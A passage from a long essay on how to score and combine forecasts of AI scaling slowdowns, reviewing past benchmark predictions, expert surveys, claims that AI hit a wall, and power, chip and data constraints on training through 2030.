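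*Forecasting Transformative AI*, by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), shows how far AI surveys have been from a proper test. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and included four calibration questions, each about the probability of an AI milestone within about three years. Two were about self-driving cars, such as whether fully autonomous ones would be available by the end of 2021. Not all the outcomes were known when they wrote, so they didn't score the answers. Instead, they separated out the 41 of 157 experts (26%) who had answered 0% or 100% to at least one of the four, because they thought nobody without inside information should be certain.

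In their statistical model, the distinction was related to how uncertain people were about the most demanding AI milestones but not to the dates they gave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The filter is also a poor substitute for scoring. No fully autonomous car was available by the end of 2021, so an expert who answered 0% got a perfect Brier score on that question, and the filter would still have flagged her. (One correct answer doesn't show that she was right to be certain.)

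Another question in the survey would have been a better test, although it is only one question, because answering it required the same judgement as forecasting an AI slowdown. In 2018, the experts saw a chart in which the computing power used for leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months, and gave the probability that this would continue for five and ten years. Their combined forecast gave a probability of more than 75% that it would continue for ten years. Doubling at that rate for a decade means growth of about 20 billion-fold, and the largest training runs have since grown much more slowly.

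### Averages, medians and more extreme forecasts

Without good seed questions, organisers usually weight all experts equally, but they still have to choose a formula for combining the forecasts. Suppose five experts put the probability of a slowdown by 2030 at 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean log-odds method converts each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a probability. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

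| Method | Combined forecast | Brier, slowdown happens | Brier, no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mean log-odds | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Mean log-odds, made more extreme | 10% | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The last row squares the odds from the row above, which is a simple way to push a forecast away from 50%.

Averaging the start and end dates of experts' ranges can give a period that none of them expects. If one expert's 90% range for a slowdown is 2027 to 2029 and another's is 2041 to 2045, the averaged range is 2034 to 2037. Organisers should instead average the probabilities the experts give each year, which keeps both periods in the forecast. On the seed questions in the 49 studies, the average of the experts' medians typically had an error 46% larger than the median of the equally weighted average of their distributions. Its error was typically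 65% larger than that of the performance-weighted version, so most of the benefit came from averaging distributions, which doesn't require seed questions.

Averages of single best guesses are also sensitive to extreme answers. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors seem to have very fat tails, so the average may never converge, no matter how many experts are asked. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast for when a single AI system would be able to do 99% of human tasks was 50 years away, while the mean was 106 years.

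One reason to make an average more extreme is that, according to *Combining probability forecasts*, any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. In the earlier example of a hundred trends, one calibrated forecaster gave them all 10%, and the other gave 50% to twenty and zero to the rest. Their average is 30% for the twenty and 5% for the eighty. Half of the twenty slow and none of the eighty do, so the average is too low for the twenty and too high for the eighty. The Good Judgment Project made its combined forecasts more extreme for a similar reason, with good results in the IARPA tournament.

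But the usual formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Squaring the odds turns the 30% into 16%, when the correct figure is 50%. The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, but here they should move away from the base rate of 10%.

Even a formula that starts from the base rate must account for how much evidence the experts share. Suppose slowdowns in general have a base rate of 20%, or odds of 0.25, and each of five experts has seen evidence that doubles the odds. Each expert then gives a probability of 33%. If they have seen five independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds should be 0.25 × 2⁵ = 8, or a probability of 89%. If they have all read the same report, the combined probability should still be 33%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the five count as about 1.2 independent experts, and the combined probability is 36%.

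An organiser who wrongly assumes independence would therefore announce 89% instead of 36%, and if no slowdown happens, the Brier score would be 0.79 instead of 0.13. *Probability forecasts and their combination* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) lists dependence among forecasters as one of the main problems in combining forecasts. The Good Judgment Project could estimate the right adjustment from hundreds of resolved questions. Nobody has such a record for AI slowdowns, and AI experts read much the same papers and have often been wrong in the same direction, so it is safer not to adjust the average.

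### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecast that AI scaling will slow by 2035 may take nine years to resolve, which is too long to wait for a score. For such cases, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed *reciprocal scoring* in 2021. Organisers form two separate groups of skilled forecasters, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and reward those who come closest. If both groups are well informed and try to be accurate, a forecaster's best strategy is to work out the right answer and assume the others will too.

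Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that soon resolved. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded by an ordinary proper scoring rule, and more accurate than a group without such rewards. The researchers also had two teams of superforecasters estimate how many Covid-19 deaths different policies would prevent, and the teams largely agreed. This shows that the method gives consistent answers, but not that the answers were right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policies.

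Reciprocal scoring discourages people from using private knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows that a crucial chip factory is two years late. She puts the chance of a slowdown at 60%, but expects the other group, which hasn't heard the news, to say 20%. She will expect to score best by answering 20%. The LEAP question about what other panellists would choose creates the same incentive. Letting the engineer share her reasons helps only if they reach the other group before it answers.

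Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect a mistake that both groups make. If the chip roadmap's 800 contributors had split into two groups in 2001 and both groups had forecast 11.5 GHz for 2010, all of them would have received excellent scores.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people expected, not simply answers that are common. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

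score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares. Suppose 30% of a panel says that AI scaling will slow by 2030, but the average prediction was 15%. Those who said yes get ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69. If the average prediction for "no" was 85%, those who said no get ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19.

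The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who expects a slowdown will usually predict more agreement with that view than a sceptic would, so she should expect her honest answer to be more common than the panel predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires a large panel whose members started from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since.

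Most of the evidence concerns honesty. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed about 2,000 psychologists and found that more of them admitted to questionable research practices when their truth serum scores determined a donation to charity. There is also some evidence about accuracy. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy found that choosing the answer that was more popular than people had predicted led to about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted.

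This works because some people know the capital and understand why others don't. But no minority already knows when AI scaling will slow. If a pessimistic essay persuades 30% of the panel to predict a slowdown while everyone expects only 15% to do so, the truth serum rewards the people the essay persuaded, whether or not it is right. If everyone predicts no slowdown and expects everyone else to do the same, the main part of everyone's score is zero, whether or not they are right.

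Other *peer-prediction* scores treat one person's answer as a forecast of another's and score it with a proper scoring rule. These also have equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer whatever they believe. Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested one such scheme in an online game in 2014. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, but most were honest when their pay did not depend on each other's reports.

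Peer scores may be more useful for weighting people who answered without knowing about the scores. In 2021, Juntao Wang, Yang Liu and Yiling Chen weighted forecasters this way in 14 sets of forecasts, using only the agreement among forecasters, and usually got more accurate combined forecasts. But if most of a panel shares an error, these weights would favour the people who share it most closely.

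### Indicator questions and coherence

Another approach is to ask about events that come sooner. A good *indicator question* resolves within a year or two and has a different probability depending on whether the slowdown is coming. Suppose an expert gives a slowdown by 2032 a 30% chance. She thinks that training compute will miss a stated growth target in 2027 with a probability of 60% if the slowdown is coming and 20% if it isn't. The chance of a miss is then

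0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

Her probability of a slowdown should rise to 56% (0.18 / 0.32) if compute misses the target and fall to 18% (0.12 / 0.68) if compute meets it. By the end of 2027, the organisers can score her 32% forecast of a miss and check whether she changed her long-run forecast as she said she would.

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and several leading indicators that analysts update often, such as time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and how much AI helps with AI research. Agreeing on what the indicators mean is harder. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about catastrophic risks from AI and people who were sceptical, and had them search for short-run questions that would settle the dispute. Participants estimated that the answers to even the best questions would close only a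 small part of the gap between the two groups.

Indicators can also mislead an entire panel. All the experts may believe that slower growth in compute means slower progress, when better algorithms will make up the difference. Those who correctly forecast the compute target would then score well even though their long-run forecast was wrong. Similarly, an indicator question about clock speeds in 2004 would have increased confidence in the chip roadmap just before its forecast failed.

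Organisers can check whether an expert's answers fit together without waiting for any outcome. A slowdown by 2030 can't be more likely than one by 2035. Similarly, if the expert above had said 50% after a miss and 30% otherwise, her overall probability should have been

0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 30% = 36%

In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to make them consistent and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average. Coherence seems to be a sign of careful thought, at least when experts don't know that organisers will test for it. But experts can use a spreadsheet to make any forecast coherent, and those who start from the same false assumption can all draw consistent conclusions from it.

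### Beliefs that move too much

Some forecasters change their minds so often that organisers can doubt their judgement before learning the outcome. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for this in 2021. If p is the probability of an event, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in her forecast. For someone who updates correctly,

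expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

News should therefore make her more certain on average, and the more her forecast moves, the more certain she should become.

Suppose an expert's yearly forecasts of a slowdown by 2035 are 20%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 20%. Each change adds 0.3² to her total movement, which comes to 0.36. Her uncertainty starts and ends at 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), so it hasn't fallen at all. She seems to be overreacting to each year's news, but one case isn't proof. Someone who updates correctly from 20% has an expected total movement of at most 0.16, and the probability of reaching 0.36 by chance is at most 0.16 / 0.36, or 44%. The test therefore needs many forecasts that respond to different news.

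Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a baseball algorithm, betting markets and individual forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. The individuals' forecasts moved more than they should have. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that the project's most accurate forecasters tended to update often and in small steps, which supports using movement as a sign of skill.

Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. One such shift doesn't show that people overreacted, since major news came out between the surveys and the respondents were not all the same. Repeated shifts in the same direction would be more troubling, because a forecaster who can predict which way her forecast will move next should move it now.

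The test also can't detect a mistake that people never revise. If every member of a panel gives a slowdown by 2035 a 20% chance and repeats that forecast each year whatever happens, both movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero, so the whole panel passes.

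## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

A mistake shared by a whole panel can be seen only once the outcomes are known. Enough forecasts of AI progress have come due since 2021 to show that most groups underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. People who announced that AI had hit a wall were also mostly wrong, at least about progress as a whole. But AI did not stall in those years, so nobody had the chance to forecast a stall correctly.

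### Benchmark forecasts from 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. He offered a prize pool of $5,000 per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
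|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead software) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had also guessed too low, thought a wider range would have had a 40% chance of saving his MMLU forecast, but only about a 10% chance of saving his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

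The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Forecasters who took the surprise seriously did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his new forecast, while the MMLU score was slightly above the middle of his forecast. He ranked himself and the forecasting site Metaculus roughly equal, followed by AI experts and then two groups of superforecasters. However, he was ranking his own forecasts alongside the others, and the comparison covered only two benchmarks. Some of the other forecasts were also for 2024, so he had to judge them using Metaculus's later expectations.

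### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The AI experts and one of the superforecaster groups in that ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. According to the institute's summary of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests, including the reading comprehension test QuALITY. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what happened.

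| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave higher probabilities on all four. If the outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. If the four outcomes had a correlation of 0.8, they would provide only as much evidence as about 1.2 independent questions, and the ratio would fall to roughly three to one, which is weak evidence in the experts' favour.

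Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. But a no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

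Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, and most participants erred in the same direction on AI. They had also read some of the same things. One participant cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". This was good advice, but it means the tournament was not an independent test of the same question.

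### LEAP and the AI researchers

Later surveys repeated the error, although some of the forecasts below have until the end of 2026 to resolve.

| Question | Forecast made | Median or individual forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Nov–Dec 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems | 2025 | Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
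| Longest 80% time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | By end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem | Dec 2024 | AI researchers: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, review incomplete |

The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the experts had not expected until the end of 2030. That score came from solving five of 15 problems, which is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time, and the best score settles the forecasting question, so an unusually easy set could determine the outcome.

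The May result for time horizons exceeded only the public's forecast. It was slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months left in the year. The Forecasting Research Institute had given panellists a baseline of 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. Growth from that baseline to the experts' year-end forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, the old average. At the recent doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours. The panel seems to have assumed that the faster growth would not last.

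The maths forecast comes from AI Impacts' survey of more than 1,000 researchers. If the researchers had assumed a constant hazard rate and a median of 2054, they would have given the event about a 4% chance by September 2026.

Whether it has happened is not quite settled. That month OpenAI announced a proof, produced by a large group of AI agents, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the proof covers a version in which an outside force drives the fluid, not the version most people mean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said the problem "has apparently been settled", but independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the proof. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's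 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, with a proof that a computer can check. If either result holds up, it happened more than 25 years before the researchers' median date.

Some forecasters did much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored their answers.

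| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

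These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Most of them already expected AI to improve quickly, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But those with the shortest timelines were no more accurate than the others. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about how much the scores matter.

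The same gap between benchmarks and dates affected Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated when AI would match humans by comparing computing power with biological benchmarks such as the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra was right about the importance of computing power, but that her date in the 2050s was about twenty years too late. That date has not been tested, since such AI does not exist yet. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra came third out of 421.

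### Todd's ranking

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared the groups' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

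The 2022 tournament supports ranking experts above superforecasters at forecasting AI, but the LEAP survey of spring 2026 doesn't. Its superforecasters expected a slightly longer time horizon by the end of 2026 than its experts did. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Some superforecasters may have caught up with the experts since 2022.

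Todd's figures mostly agree with the original sources. He puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 at 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33% for GPT-5.2 on hard problems. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems. Todd also writes that in April AI reached the three-hour horizon most people expected, but METR published that result in May, and it was below the experts' median.

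He also scores his own five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside his ranges, and in both misses AI improved faster than he had expected. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved maths problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". His revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Five questions about one fast-growing industry provide little independent evidence, so the ranking could depend on a few surprises that affected several questions at once.

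Todd's explanation of his misses is probably more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, going from 2% to 4% takes almost as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the next gain to be another two points will therefore forecast far too low a score.

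Averaging two trends was a reasonable response to that uncertainty. If growth had returned to its earlier rate, the same method would have made his forecasts too high, and Todd might have concluded that he had believed too much hype.

Naam's objection about real work also applies to Todd's comparison. Naam thinks that relying on tasks a computer can mark favours clear-cut problems over messy ones, so the forecasters who came closest on benchmark scores may still have been too optimistic about useful work. But revenue is evidence against this. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

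### Company leaders who were too early

Todd suggests that if a company leader said something would happen within six months, it usually happened within six to 18. This is a looser standard than the one Fye and colleagues used for older technologies, under which an event forecast for six months away would have to happen between about four and eight months after the forecast.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. By September 2026, this little-known site had graded five prominent predictions and found one correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. The four it marked wrong were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and a much older claim about radiologists.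 The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% hit rate doesn't represent company leaders' predictions in general. Some of the verdicts also depend on definitions, such as whose code counts or what it means for an agent to join the workforce.

Both assessments can be right. A leader who predicts an event a year too early is wrong, but misses by less than a researcher who predicted it for 2054. However, Todd's comparison can make leaders look more accurate than they are, because nobody can measure the delay for something that still hasn't happened. For example, AI smarter than any human may arrive one year later than predicted, or thirty years later.

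Some predictions have also been repeated for years without coming true. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was at most a year or so away. If he meant a 50% chance each time and those odds were accurate, ten failures in a row would happen about once in a thousand times.

Anthropic's official forecast is nearly due. In March 2025, the company said it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* If Todd's allowance of up to three times the stated delay applied here, the forecast could not be judged wrong until about the end of 2030.

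### Claims that AI had hit a wall

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Read as a forecast that AI progress would stall, it was wrong. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, which means improving models only by making them bigger. He thinks much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and software that checks a model's work.

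Judged separately, the narrower claim also did poorly at first. Steinhardt attributes most of the rise in MMLU scores in the year to June 2023 to scaling, because GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. The causes of later gains are harder to separate, and the essay gave no date or growth rate by which to judge the claim. Marcus made a clearer mistake in 2025. According to Todd, he called it "pure fantasy" when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics.

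Reports of a plateau returned in November 2024, when The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters wrote that OpenAI and other developers were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from larger models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, which gained much of its ability from later stages of training.

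The claim that AI progress in general had reached a plateau was another false alarm, though it may have been partly right about pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that companies had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's without any very large jump in capability. Todd, however, counts pretraining among the methods that have kept working. Zvi reports that OpenAI has since published figures showing how its pretrained models have become better at predicting text. Better data or algorithms could explain some of that improvement, so the figures don't show how much size alone still helps.

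Many people had expected a leap from GPT-5, so when OpenAI released it in August 2025, they were disappointed and thought progress was slowing. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, describes its benchmark gains as marginal and says that Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November. But METR's measurements suggest GPT-5 was an ordinary step, since its gain over OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, corresponds to a doubling time of roughly seven months.

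The experts in Landymore's article were more careful than its headline. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but he called a stall the less likely scenario, so continued progress doesn't prove him wrong. The sigmoid fit of February 2026 put the inflection point of growth in the past. That is a more specific claim, and later results count more heavily against it.

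### Timelines that lengthened and shortened again

GPT-5 also changed forecasts that weren't about whether progress would stall. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was just over two hours, and he concluded that artificial general intelligence before 2029 was substantially less likely. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically, but suspected that much of the difference was a one-time jump when o3 came out.

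Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months later, with a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's newer tasks. The progress in the fast scenario had happened, but later than forecast. Greenblatt's update was still reasonable, because the missing leap was real evidence against the fastest forecasts, even though the update moved his forecast away from what eventually happened.

Others changed their minds in both directions within months. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, recounts that the podcaster Rob Wiblin concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, then publicly reversed his view, citing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's revenue and METR's chart. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away. By December he was describing a dramatic change in programming, without giving a new date for artificial general intelligence.

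Repeated reversals like these can suggest overreaction, even when each one feels justified. Suppose a forecaster's probability of artificial general intelligence by 2030 falls from 40% to 25% after a disappointing launch, then rises to 45% after an impressive one. Her forecast has moved a lot, but she is slightly less certain than when she began. If her forecast kept swinging like this with each launch, she would probably fail Augenblick and Rabin's test for overreaction.

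Many people also reacted to the same launches, so organisers counting how many experts have changed their minds should ask what each learned that the others didn't know.

### Scoring stall forecasts when nothing stalled

Overall AI progress has continued since 2021, so forecasts from this period fill only one column of the four-cell table of trends and forecasts. They can show who wrongly predicted a slowdown in overall progress, but not who would correctly predict or miss a real one, because none has occurred.

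Suppose Gina always gives AI progress a 2% chance of slowing in a given year. Hugo normally gives 10%, but raises it to 60% when he finds a constraint that will slow the trend. Over four years without a slowdown, Gina's average Brier score is 0.0004 and Hugo's is 0.01, so she looks better. If a slowdown happens in one year out of ten, their long-run averages are 0.096 and 0.025. Hugo is much the better forecaster in that case, but scores from years without a slowdown don't show it.

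Several years without a slowdown can still be strong evidence against extreme forecasts. The probability of going four years without one is 92% if the yearly chance of a slowdown is 2%, 66% if it is 10%, and only 6% if it is 50%. Four such years therefore favour 2% over 50% by about 15 to one, but 2% over 10% by only 1.4 to one. People who kept saying that a stall was imminent have lost credibility, while a forecaster who repeatedly said 10% has lost very little.

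The climate questions in the 2022 tournament come closest to testing how well people forecast disappointing progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, whereas the experts were closer on AI. Superforecasters may expect less change than specialists do, which would make them more accurate when a technology disappoints but less accurate when it speeds up. Two questions are too few to establish this, and neither technology had a long trend that stalled. Still, an organiser who weighted people only by their AI forecasts since 2022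 could give too little weight to the more cautious forecasters, who were closer on hydrogen.

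## Current estimates of when AI scaling will slow

Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AI slowdowns, so readers have to judge current estimates by the reasoning behind them. Most estimates are about inputs such as chips, power and text, because these are easier to count than capability. Others are judgements by individual experts or panels, who seldom give a growth rate or a probability.

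### Power, chips, data and latency to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, which would take them to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Epoch AI concluded that such a run will probably be feasible, and gave a range for each constraint.

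| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across a US network of data centres (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

(Latency is a limit because each step of training has to wait for the one before, so at some point adding chips no longer helps.)

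Epoch expects power to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 27 megawatts, and a 2030 training run that kept to the trend would need 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch assumes that chips will be four times as efficient by then, that less precise arithmetic will double that efficiency, and that runs will last three times as long. The run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. US data centres should have about 30 gigawatts available for AI. If the largest company controls a third of that and puts 80% of its share into one run, that run would have 8 gigawatts.

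That is a thin margin, but a mistake in it would not move the date much. If runs grow fourfold a year, halving the available power brings the limit forward by only six months. The date in Hubbert's forecast for US oil was similarly insensitive to errors in the estimated supply.

Even the bottom of Epoch's range for a network would be a borderline slowdown. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, or 25 times as many as GPT-4's. If the largest run in mid-2030 reached only the bottom of the range, 1,000 times GPT-4's, training compute would have grown about 2.1-fold a year since Grok 4. That is 53% of the earlier growth rate, which would narrowly miss counting as a slowdown if growth has to fall by half.

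Data-centre construction has kept up with AI scaling so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase per year. Training compute would have to grow at about the same rate after Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by mid-2030. Public opposition could still slow construction. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

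Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also forecasts that the main trends will continue to 2030, but its figures imply that they can't all continue for much longer. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips grows 2.3-fold. A single large training run uses about 2.5% of that capacity. At those growth rates, such a run would need all of the capacity after five or six years, although longer runs could delay this a little.

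### Longer waits and larger shares

Epoch AI's first analysis did not consider whether investors would pay. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will spend in stages, checking the returns before starting the next, and that larger stages take longer. A company can buy chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years, and an investment of $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

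Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

Epoch's five-year delay is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the date by less than two years. Epoch lets the delays accumulate from stage to stage but doesn't give the formula. It also thinks waits could plausibly grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and notes that xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days. If 2035 is right, growth would average about 1.5-fold a year, again just over half the earlier rate.

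Spending has sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. This doesn't refute the argument, because companies planned much of today's capacity years ago. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* calculates that OpenAI's plans imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027, a mild slowdown from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

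Three other sources of growth will also run out.

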